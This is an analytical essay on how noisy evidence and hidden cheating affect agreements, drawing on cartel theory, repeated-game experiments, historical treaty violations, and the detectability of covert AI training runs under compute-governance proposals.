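If the threat of punishment works, nobody cheats, so every alarm is false and everyone knows it. The parties must still punish, because a party that expected forgiveness would start cheating. In Green and Porter's model, cartels fight price wars for this reason even though no member has cheated. A president would probably struggle to explain to the public why the country must resume an arms race over a violation that probably did not happen. Governments may therefore forgive more alarms than the theory allows, and their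 rivals may come to rely on that forgiveness.

When evidence is doubtful, it is usually more efficient to punish severely but only on the strongest evidence than to punish mildly. The economist David Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that a milder punishment needs a broader trigger, which distinguishes less well between good and bad behaviour. In the example of the country that might run 110 units, deterring the violation with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent takes a punishment of 12 periods, and the agreement is worth 15.1. With a permanent punishment and a false-alarm rate of 2.2 percent, the agreement is worth 16.7.

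That advice assumes that everyone knows the error rate, but American officials probably did not know it when they accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit. A permanent punishment would have ended the agreement over a mistake that a temporary one would have left time to discover. So when inspectors may be wrong about how reliable their instruments are, temporary punishment is safer than the formula suggests.

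### Choosing something that others can count

Cartels can also make cheating easier to notice by changing what they agree on. Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats policing a cartel as a problem in the theory of information. A firm can agree to a high price in public and offer a large customer a secret discount. Its rivals see only that they have lost the customer, which might have happened anyway.

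*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares colluding firms to a dice player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. The player may have been unlucky. If the true chance of losing a round is 30 percent, a result at least this bad happens about 8 percent of the time. Losing at least 40 rounds out of 100 happens only about 2 percent of the time, and losing at least 400 out of 1,000 practically never happens. A cheat who keeps taking the same small advantage will therefore give himself away, but only after he has gained from it many times.

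Stigler thought agreeing on market shares was probably the most effective protection against secret discounts. A firm cuts its price to win more customers. If the others can check how much it sells, and it has to compensate them for selling more than its share, a discount only reduces its income, so the cartel no longer needs to know what each customer pays. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study such cartels, whose members can observe the quantities sold but not each other's prices. Members of some real cartels hired an accounting firm to audit one another's sales reports.

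Stigler's argument supports partial limits, as long as the parties can find the right thing to limit. Every cartel limits production without stopping it, and some cartels have lasted without a court to enforce them. The parties have to limit a quantity that is easy to observe and that a cheater would have to exceed in order to benefit. The SALT limits met only the first condition, because they counted launchers and not warheads.

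### How people respond to noisy evidence

Theory allows many equilibria, including one in which nobody ever cooperates, so it cannot predict how people will treat uncertain evidence. Several laboratory experiments have studied the question.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had pairs of participants play a repeated prisoners' dilemma. After each round, the game had a seven in eight chance of continuing. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of one in eight. Players saw the move their partner ended up making, but not the one the partner had intended.

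Under these rules, a player who stopped cooperating for good after one hostile move would have done badly. Even if both players always tried to cooperate, at least one of their moves would go wrong in 23 percent of rounds, so cooperation would end after about four rounds on average in an eight-round game. A given partner had only a 1 in 64 chance of making mistakes in both of two consecutive rounds, so two hostile moves in a row are much better evidence of bad intentions than one.

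Many players seem to have understood this. When the benefits of cooperation were large enough to make it an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after the first hostile move. Many were also forgiving and tried to return to cooperation after a punishment. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones in these treatments. Players cooperated much less when the benefits were too small to support cooperation.

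*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) kept the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma the same and varied what the players could learn. Under perfect monitoring, each player saw exactly what the other had done. Under public monitoring, both saw the same reports, which were sometimes wrong. Under private monitoring, the reports were also sometimes wrong, and neither player knew what the other had been told.

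The participants sustained cooperation in all three treatments, even under private monitoring, which ought to be the hardest case. If a false report leads one player to retaliate under private monitoring, the other sees an attack for no apparent reason and may retaliate in turn. When the reports were unreliable, the participants used more complex and more lenient strategies, which offset part of the damage from the noise.

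A joint inspectorate gives all treaty members the same evidence, so they at least know why a punishment has begun. A government that relies on its own spies may be unable to explain its response without revealing how it learned of the violation. Iklé thought that evidence of a violation had to impress the public as authoritative and impartial, and a joint inspectorate is more likely to provide such evidence.

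In both experiments, a player could punish only by withdrawing cooperation. In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) instead let group members fine one another. Groups of three played 50 rounds, and in each round each member either contributed to a common project or kept the money. In some groups, the record of contributions was accurate. In others, each contribution had a 10 percent chance of being recorded as a failure to contribute. Some groups could not fine anyone. In the rest, a member could give up one point to take three from another member, or six in the most severe version.

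When the record was accurate, stronger punishments made groups better off, even after subtracting the cost of the fines. When it was unreliable, groups with the ordinary punishment earned less than groups with none, and this did not improve with experience. Groups with the severe punishment cooperated more, but the fines used up the extra gains, leaving these groups about as well off as they would have been without any punishment.

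Fines worked so badly because many of them fell on people who had done nothing wrong, and the share of such mistaken punishments rises as a group behaves better. If members contribute 90 percent of the time, 10 percent of records correctly show no contribution and another 9 percent show none by mistake, so almost half of the accused are innocent. If members contribute 95 percent of the time, about two thirds of the accused are innocent.

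In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) varied how accurately group members could see one another's contributions. Participants were willing to punish even when their information was poor. Once the information was noisy enough, punishment no longer produced high contributions, and it left groups worse off than they would have been without the power to punish. The paper recommends high standards of proof, or no sanctions at all, when evidence is unreliable.

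Players in the first two experiments were lenient and those in the last were quick to punish, possibly because the punishments work differently. In a two-person dilemma, a player who retaliates risks ending her own cooperation with the other player and soon sees the harm done by a mistake. A fine costs the person who imposes it much less than the person who pays it. States can punish in both ways, by suspending their own compliance or by imposing sanctions. In an agreement with many members, suspension also harms those who have kept their word, which makes sanctions more attractive and the results of the experiments with fines more worrying.

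### From students to governments

The participants in such experiments are mostly students who play anonymously for small sums. Governments have advisers, intelligence agencies and months to think. They can also ask a rival to explain suspicious evidence, which the players could not do. But they also face domestic opponents who may accuse them of weakness. These differences could make governments more or less cooperative than the players, so no one can predict from the experiments how often states will cooperate or how many alarms they will tolerate.

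These experiments are more useful for comparisons. Ambrus and Greiner offered the same punishments to similar people and found that punishment helped when records were accurate and did harm when they were unreliable. The false accusations behind this result follow from the error rate, whatever the stakes or the participants' ages. Governments probably face the same problem, and while the participants played under fixed error rates, governments may not know how reliable their instruments are.

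The evidence for leniency is harder to apply outside the laboratory. In the laboratory, a player who ignores the first hostile move loses a little money and can retaliate in the next round. The United States could also be patient over Krasnoyarsk, because a single unfinished radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. A country that had given up all its nuclear weapons might not be able to wait for a second piece of evidence that its rival had kept some. Leniency is therefore safest under a partial limit that leaves each side strong enough to survive a violation, which is also where ambiguous evidence makes leniency most necessary. Clearer evidence would reduce the need for leniency under a prohibition, but there is less room for error if the evidence is ambiguous.

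## Four agreements that were broken in secret

Governments and companies have secretly broken both partial limits and prohibitions, and these cases are in some ways less artificial than laboratory experiments. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 and the whaling quotas after the Second World War were partial limits. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol's ban on producing CFC-11, a chemical that damages the ozone layer, are prohibitions. One limit and one prohibition held up fairly well despite some cheating, and the other two failed badly.

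### Ships that rivals could count but not weigh

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and no new cruiser could exceed 10,000. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 cut the British and American fleets to 15 capital ships each and the Japanese fleet to nine. Each government declared the tonnage of its own ships, and the others could check it only through attachés, spies and published photographs.

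Historians have found no battleship that a party hid from the others, but several ships weighed more than their governments declared. A ship's weight is hard to judge from outside. It equals the weight of the water the ship displaces, so an observer has to know the shape of the hull below the waterline. The treaty limits excluded fuel, so the observer also has to know how full the tanks are.

Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons and its battleship Littorio at 35,000 tons, but the cruisers weighed about 11,500 tons and Littorio more than 40,000. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons but designed them to weigh about 9,500, and the finished ships were heavier still. Ships often turn out heavier than their designers intend, so a small excess could be innocent, as could a nuclear test slightly above 150 kilotons, but an extra 5,000 tons was harder to explain.

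Britain got a close look at the Italian cruiser Gorizia in August 1936, when an explosion damaged the ship and it had to enter a dry dock at Gibraltar. This hardly mattered by then, because Japan had announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and the limits in both treaties would expire at the end of 1936.

Under the same treaties, the same governments mostly obeyed the limit on the number of battleships, which others could count, but cheated on the weight of each ship because it was hard to verify. Ease of detection may not fully explain the difference, since an extra battleship would have alarmed rivals more than 15 percent of extra weight on a ship they already knew about. The cheating that other navies missed therefore mostly did them little harm.

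### Whales that only the whalers counted

Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. The commission that runs it set catch limits, seasons and minimum whale lengths, and banned hunting some species. It limited the total Antarctic catch in "blue whale units", where one unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Whalers reported their own catches.

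The Soviet Union began falsifying its whaling reports in 1948. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham use formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers to estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left nearly 180,000 of them unreported. In the 1962–63 Antarctic season, the Soviet Union took almost 34 percent of the total catch, though it had agreed to take 20 percent.

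State planners set production targets without regard to how many whales were left. Crews that met the targets earned bonuses of 25 to 60 percent of their salaries, and planners often set the next year's target at the level the crews had just reached. In 1966, one fleet took 73 percent of its catch in violation of the whaling rules and still missed its target.

Because the rules included both limits and bans, the same crews faced both, with nobody checking either.

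| Whales | Rule | Killed | Reported | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm (Antarctic) | Hunting allowed above a minimum length | 116,147 | 74,834 | 36% |
| Humpback (Antarctic) | Short seasons, then a full ban from 1963 | 48,721 | 2,710 | 94% |
| Right (Southern Hemisphere) | Full ban throughout | 3,368 | 4 | 99.9% |
| Right (North Pacific) | Full ban throughout | 681 | 11 | 98% |

A right whale on deck would have proved a violation, but no outsider was there to see it. The bans also gave crews more reason to lie, because reporting even one right whale meant admitting a violation, while a fleet could report only two thirds of its sperm whales without attracting attention.

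The fleets reported killing about 18 percent more Antarctic fin whales, which they could lawfully hunt, than they actually did. Ivashchenko and Clapham are not sure why, but suggest that the extra whales may have made the reported catch match the amount of oil and meat. If so, the fleets used false reports of lawful catches to hide unlawful ones.

Small violations also did more damage when few whales were left. The 681 right whales killed in the North Pacific were a tiny part of the Soviet catch, but they probably included most of the eastern population, which a later estimate put at 30 animals.

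The false reports also distorted the rules. Soviet fleets killed many small female sperm whales and reported them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt females, which were already severely depleted. Regulators need to know how much of an activity is going on to decide how much to permit, so cheaters can influence the limit by misreporting. This risk is smaller under a total ban because the limit is already set at zero.

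Other whaling countries had plenty of hints. In the early 1960s, humpbacks off eastern Australia and New Zealand disappeared so quickly that the shore whaling stations had to close. The Soviet Union was running four Antarctic fleets to catch a quota that two could have managed. Its whalers returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but said they had found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Three scientists who assessed the Antarctic stocks for the commission thought the Soviet figures so strange that they ignored most of them.

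Nobody made a formal accusation at the commission, however. Norwegian whalers and officials discussed Soviet cheating among themselves but feared that the Soviet Union would leave the commission. The convention also had no procedure for reporting another member's violations. Better evidence might have led to an accusation, since few people suspected how large the illegal catches were. The Russian scientist Alexey Yablokov revealed the campaign in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

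### Observers, and then a moratorium

Norway first proposed international observers in 1954, but none boarded whaling ships until 1972. Soviet delegates refused to discuss the plan while some whaling countries were outside the convention, asked for observers from communist countries only, and then insisted on renegotiating catch shares first.

Soviet officials evidently expected observers to reduce illegal whaling. A secret report from the 1961–62 season cited an estimate that Soviet Antarctic fleets killed 60 percent of their whales illegally, and predicted that foreign inspection would end all of these illegal kills. In each of the last four seasons before the observers arrived, the fleets took more than 2,000 blue whale units against a quota of less than 1,000. Ivashchenko and Clapham say the large-scale illegal hunting stopped in 1972.

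Some cheating continued even though Japanese and Soviet observers watched each other's fleets. Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues point out in *Implications of SC/61/IA 20* that the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan at sea, which gave Japan a stake in the Soviet hunt, and that some observers were complicit. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year of the scheme. The hunters radioed ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer, and half an hour was enough to cut up a whale.

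Japan, like the Soviet Union, falsified its reports. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared Japanese reports on female sperm whales in the Southern Hemisphere with true measurements from a Soviet fleet that hunted in similar waters. From 1960 to 1971, Japan reported that 98.1 percent of its 5,799 females met the minimum length of 11.6 metres. Only 2.8 percent of the 5,536 Soviet females did. Almost nine tenths of the lengths Japan reported were between 11.6 and 12.0 metres, which is not believable for any species of whale. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) found a similar mismatch in the North Pacific.

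After 1971, the share of female whales in Japan's reported catch that met the old minimum length fell to 9.1 percent. Clapham and Ivashchenko interpret this as further evidence of earlier cheating, which the observers then made much harder. But the commission also lowered the minimum to 9.2 metres in 1972, so crews no longer had a reason to add half a metre to the reported length of an 11-metre whale. The fall supports the claim that the earlier lengths were false, but it does not show how much the observers reduced cheating.

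In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Today in Conservation's *Commercial Whaling Banned (1982)* (2020) explains that a table of catch limits many pages long could now be reduced to a single number, zero. The Soviet Union lodged an objection, which exempted it from the moratorium, but stopped whaling in 1987 anyway. Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute this to the moratorium and the cost of running the last Soviet fleet. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) reports that whaling was already in decline before the vote and that some countries had given it up. This makes it hard to tell how much the move to zero accomplished.

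Most commercial whaling since then has been open. Norway hunts under an objection. Japan hunted under permits for scientific research, a practice the International Court of Justice ruled against in 2014. Japan left the commission in 2019. Iceland, the only other country still whaling commercially, plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban it (The Straits Times, *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated*, 2026). An attempt to allow commercial whaling again failed at the commission's latest meeting (Kessler, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026).

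But whalers have hunted in secret under the moratorium too. Genetic tests on whale meat in Japanese and South Korean markets have repeatedly found illegally caught species. *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales* says that scientific whaling and accidental catches in fishing nets provide cover for continued illegal hunting.

Norway and Japan keep DNA registers of the whales they kill legally, so a tester could in principle check any piece of meat against them. But when Ivashchenko and Clapham wrote, neither country allowed independent oversight of its register. The Norwegian whale scientist Lars Walløe told *Science* that whalers now hunt for meat instead of oil and have less incentive to deceive. That may well be true of the large fleets, but the market tests suggest that some incentive remains.

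### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits making or keeping biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It provides for no inspections, but a member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, so signing required it to give up little more.

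The Soviet Union expanded its programme after it signed. In the early 1970s it supplemented its military laboratories with Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly worked on civilian medicines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. With the American programme gone, the Soviet Union could expect an advantage it would not have had in an open race.

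In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation but had no right to send inspectors, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Better evidence came from defectors such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the Biopreparat institutes and reached Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

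Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and Russia's main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. In compliance reports from the 2020s, the United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, so the exposure did not clearly end the violation.

Finding anthrax in a Soviet institute would not have proved a violation either, because members may grow dangerous microbes for vaccines and protective research. Inspectors would have had to judge whether there was too much anthrax and what it was for, as they would under a partial limit.

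Inspectors might also have missed the programme for a long time. UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had far more access than the Soviet Union would have accepted, but they didn't get Iraq to admit producing biological weapons until 1995.

### Measuring a ban from the air

The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers used the chemical mainly to make insulating foam. Governments report their own production to a UN secretariat, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006. But CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere, so scientists can measure it without visiting a factory or asking permission, much as seismologists can monitor nuclear tests from abroad.

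Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used air samples from remote sites around the world to track the concentration of CFC-11. It fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017. The upper atmosphere destroys the gas at a fairly steady rate, so a slower decline suggests that more of it is entering the air. They estimated that annual emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 (plus or minus 5,000).

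There were possible explanations other than a new factory. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still held a large stock of CFC-11, which could leak legally. Even before the increase, emissions were more than four times the size of the suspected violation, so a high reading at one station did not prove a violation. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could also have slowed the decline.

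Montzka and colleagues tested these possibilities in several ways. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, which their simulations could reproduce only if emissions had increased. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with industrial gases from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013. Old foam could explain the change only if the share of its CFC-11 that leaked each year had doubled in 15 years. Atmospheric changes could account for at most half of the estimated increase. The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it.

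The global measurements could not show who was responsible. Stations in South Korea and Japan were close enough to detect emissions from eastern China, and in 2019 Rigby, Park and colleagues used them to trace a substantial part of the global increase to that region, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Earlier investigations by journalists and an environmental group had suggested that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants.

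*A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) reports that the region's emissions had fallen to 5.0 gigagrams a year by 2019, below their level before the increase. The timing suggests that exposure and the closures worked, although the measurements cannot show why producers stopped.

The method can miss small increases in emissions. If the uncertainty of 5 gigagrams is one standard error, then under the detection rule from the earlier examples, emissions would have to rise by about 15 gigagrams for scientists to have a 90 percent chance of noticing from the global estimate alone. That is about 4 percent of the peak emissions of the late 1980s. The evidence from Hawaii and the difference between the hemispheres improved their chances, but they might still miss a few gigagrams a year emitted far from any regional station.

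### Comparing the four

| Agreement | Independent measurement | Hidden excess | Time before clear exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits | Rivals could count ships but not weigh them | Around 15% on some ships | A few years for the Zara class |
| Whaling quotas | None before 1972 | About a third of all whales killed | 46 years |
| Biological weapons ban | None | A large weapons programme | 17 years |
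| CFC-11 production ban | Air samples | About 13 gigagrams a year | About 5 years |

Independent measurement separates the successes from the failures fairly well, whereas the choice between a limit and a ban does not. With only four cases, however, other explanations also fit. The Soviet government was responsible for both failures, and a closed state without a free press can hide more than most. Private manufacturers probably made the CFC-11, and the Chinese government could shut them down, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could shut down the Soviet government's own programme.

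Comparisons within a single case are more useful because the government stays the same. Naval powers cheated on the weight of their ships but not on the number of battleships. The Soviet Union stopped most of its illegal whaling when observers came aboard, even though whaling was still limited by a quota rather than banned. Japan falsified whale lengths while it had elections and a free press, so weak monitoring can lead to cheating in democracies too. When nobody was checking, the fleets that ignored quotas also hunted right whales despite a complete ban.

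Whaling also shows that it matters who does the measuring. Observers from a country that bought the meat were less reliable than an air sample that any laboratory could analyse. But even independent evidence helps only if somebody acts on it. Everyone in the industry could see the collapse of the humpbacks years before the observers arrived.

Judging agreements by their known violations can also favor those with weak monitoring, because that is where violations are most likely to go undiscovered. If two treaties each suffer ten secret violations, and inspectors discover eight under one and one under the other, the treaty with the better inspectors will appear to have been violated more often.

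Historians can include Soviet whaling among these cases only because some biologists secretly kept the true figures. Without those figures, the official statistics would probably still show that the Soviet Union killed just four right whales in the Southern Hemisphere.

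## How much AI training can be hidden

Unlike CFC-11 production, AI training leaves no trace in the air for scientists to measure. Outsiders can look for the chips, buildings and electricity it requires, but inference (running a finished model to answer users) requires them too.

The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, each chip performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations, above which the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations, would therefore need 800 chips running for a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations, above which a California law regulates developers, would need 8,000.

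### Counting chips

Advanced AI chips are very hard to make in secret. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips. The survey comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to developing superhuman AI.

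Scher and Thiergart would rather follow each chip from the factory to a data centre than search for secret data centres. They think governments could set up a register of chip owners and locations in less than a year, if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. Chips that securely report their own location would take at least two years, because existing chips may not withstand tampering by a determined government.

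A register also has to cover the chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, including small companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

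A million chips is only 5 percent of the total, but if each matched an H100, they could complete 125 training runs a year of 10²⁶ operations each. The chips probably belong to many owners, most with nothing to hide, so a secret programme would have far fewer. But in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer (2026) thinks it would be hard to know whether a government had diverted 5 percent of its computing power. Intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden tanks, warheads and similar assets had a median error of 15 percent.

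If the parties track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, so they only need to search for hidden chips when the agreement begins. The chips they miss could still be useful for years.

### What satellites and power records can find

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimated how large a data centre has to be for outsiders to notice it. The table adds how long a data centre of each size would take to complete a training run at 40 percent of its chips' full speed.

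| H100s or equivalent | Power | Detection by satellite, without concealment | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly reliable | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Difficult | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Infeasible | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |

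Cooling equipment is the main clue to a hidden data centre. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

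The 10-megawatt threshold is based on a single study by Clymer, whose classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If inspectors wrongly suspected 1 percent of the sites above 0.1 megawatts, they would have to investigate 100 to 300 false alarms. Many other businesses use a steady 0.1 megawatts, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the records.

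Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner actively conceals it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Even 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in ten months.

A country that wants to secretly exceed 10²⁶ operations within a year needs about 8,000 chips in one place, but exceeding 10²⁴ takes only 80. A high limit is therefore easier to police from outside than a low one, which supports Wiesner's view that inspection has to improve as the permitted level falls.

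### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also divide a training run among sites too small to attract attention. The chips in a training run normally exchange huge amounts of data over very fast links, so companies put them in one building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model and combine results with the other sites less often.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulator to estimate what this would cost. In the simulation, each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty requires registration. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, and the developer has about two years, with the authorities looking for it.

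| Size of run | Cost of hardware | Sites | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ operations | $31 million | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ operations | $3.8 billion | About 4,700 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column adjusts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. The $3.8 billion run would break a limit of 10²⁶, but by this estimate its model would be no better than one from an efficient run using about a fifth as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used that much to train GPT-4, released in 2023, although a developer using newer algorithms would get a better model from the same compute. Rahman thinks the adjustment is too harsh when the inefficiency is modest, because developers often choose smaller models that are cheaper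 to run.

The evidence is much stronger for small runs. The largest published run that used these methods took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the size of the smallest run in the table and a two-hundredth the size of the largest. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman considers it a robust finding that distributed training can exceed existing and proposed thresholds, but considers the precise figures above 10²⁶ operations very uncertain. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough data and can keep the secret for two years. A faster run would need more hardware and sites.

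A small training run is cheaper than a large one and much safer for the violator, because it uses fewer sites that could be discovered. Suppose each site has a 0.1 percent chance of being discovered in a year, independently of the others. Over two years, the authorities would have a 0.4 percent chance of finding at least one site if there were two, a 7 percent chance if there were 34 and a 99.99 percent chance if there were 4,700.

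Finding a site might not prove a violation, however. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft treaty already prohibited linking small sites for a banned training run, but that an owner could deny having done so. A ban that exempts small clusters therefore gives a violator the same kind of innocent explanation as a partial limit does.

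Rahman proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A violator would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and a 10²⁵ run would cost about 50% more. The next table gives Rahman's ratings of this and other measures.

| Measure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against governments |
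|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Registration based on memory | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Whistleblowers are a promising way to detect hidden training because somebody has to buy, install and repair the equipment at every site. Relying on them also requires no new technology. But a whistleblower programme run by one country may not reach people working for another government. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years despite its many employees, and a training run can finish in months, possibly before anyone reports it.

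Governments could also lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

### Better algorithms

A limit on training compute also weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Rahman cites an estimate that algorithms for pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of training, have become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. Training it secretly over ten months would require 10,000 chips now, 1,000 in two years and 100 in four. Satellites can usually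 find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but one with 100 would fit in a container.

As algorithms improve, an unchanged limit permits more capable models every year, but if the parties lower it, they have to look for smaller data centres. *The Closing Window* argues that training thresholds work only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain safe. Better algorithms can undermine both conditions.

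An agreement might therefore have to restrict research as well. Rahman assumes that algorithms would still become 50 percent more efficient each year under MIRI's treaty, which restricts research. The tenfold fall in compute would then take almost six years instead of two. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such rules, some meant to uncover secret projects. But research on algorithms may need much less compute than a frontier training run. Clymer thinks developers might make rapid progress by training thousands of small models.

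A disadvantage of partial limits is that companies still allowed to do some training will use it to test better algorithms. A secret programme could then adopt the algorithms that these companies publish or that its spies steal. A halt reduces this problem only if it also covers research.

### What the declared chips are doing

Inspectors can learn where a chip is from its registration, but they also need to know what it is being used for. If an agreement required owners to switch off every chip, inspectors would only have to check that the chips drew no power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the reliable last resort. But most proposals for a halt would let chips keep serving users, because businesses and public services depend on them. Such a halt would ban training but allow other computing, so a secret training run could still be hidden among lawful work.

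Inspectors can check for hidden training by accounting for the chips' time. The operator keeps a record of every job, inspectors re-run some of the jobs to confirm the record, and the operator shows that too little time is left for a prohibited run. If 1 percent of the job records were false, re-running 300 jobs chosen at random would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

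The records have to be nearly complete, though. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes only 0.8 percent of the chips' time in a year. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of that time, compared with 92 percent for a run of 10²⁶.

Re-running jobs also requires access to the code and the model, which a government may consider as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the checks in a data centre that both sides trust to reveal only whether the record is correct, but they think one would be hard to build.

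Inspectors could measure electricity from outside the chips, which would reveal less about the code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes two earlier classifiers that recognised training with 97 to 98 percent accuracy. One used the current drawn by a chip, and the other used the chip's own activity data. But designers can train such a classifier only on the disguises they anticipate.

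*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that power measurements alone constrain hidden computation only weakly. Even in the case most favourable to inspectors, in which declared jobs are rerun as a check, the measurements could not rule out hidden work equal to about 6 percent of a machine's capacity. If the same share could be hidden across 100,000 H100s, it would amount to almost 2 × 10²⁶ operations a year. The amount of work that could be hidden also grows with the amount declared.

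Inspectors enforcing a halt have to find out whether any of the computing is training, while those enforcing a partial limit also have to find out how much is training and what kind. Suppose a company may use 10²⁶ operations a year for training and inspectors measure the amount with the 10 percent error of the earlier example. They could reliably detect an excess only if it were at least about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the estimated compute used to train GPT-4.

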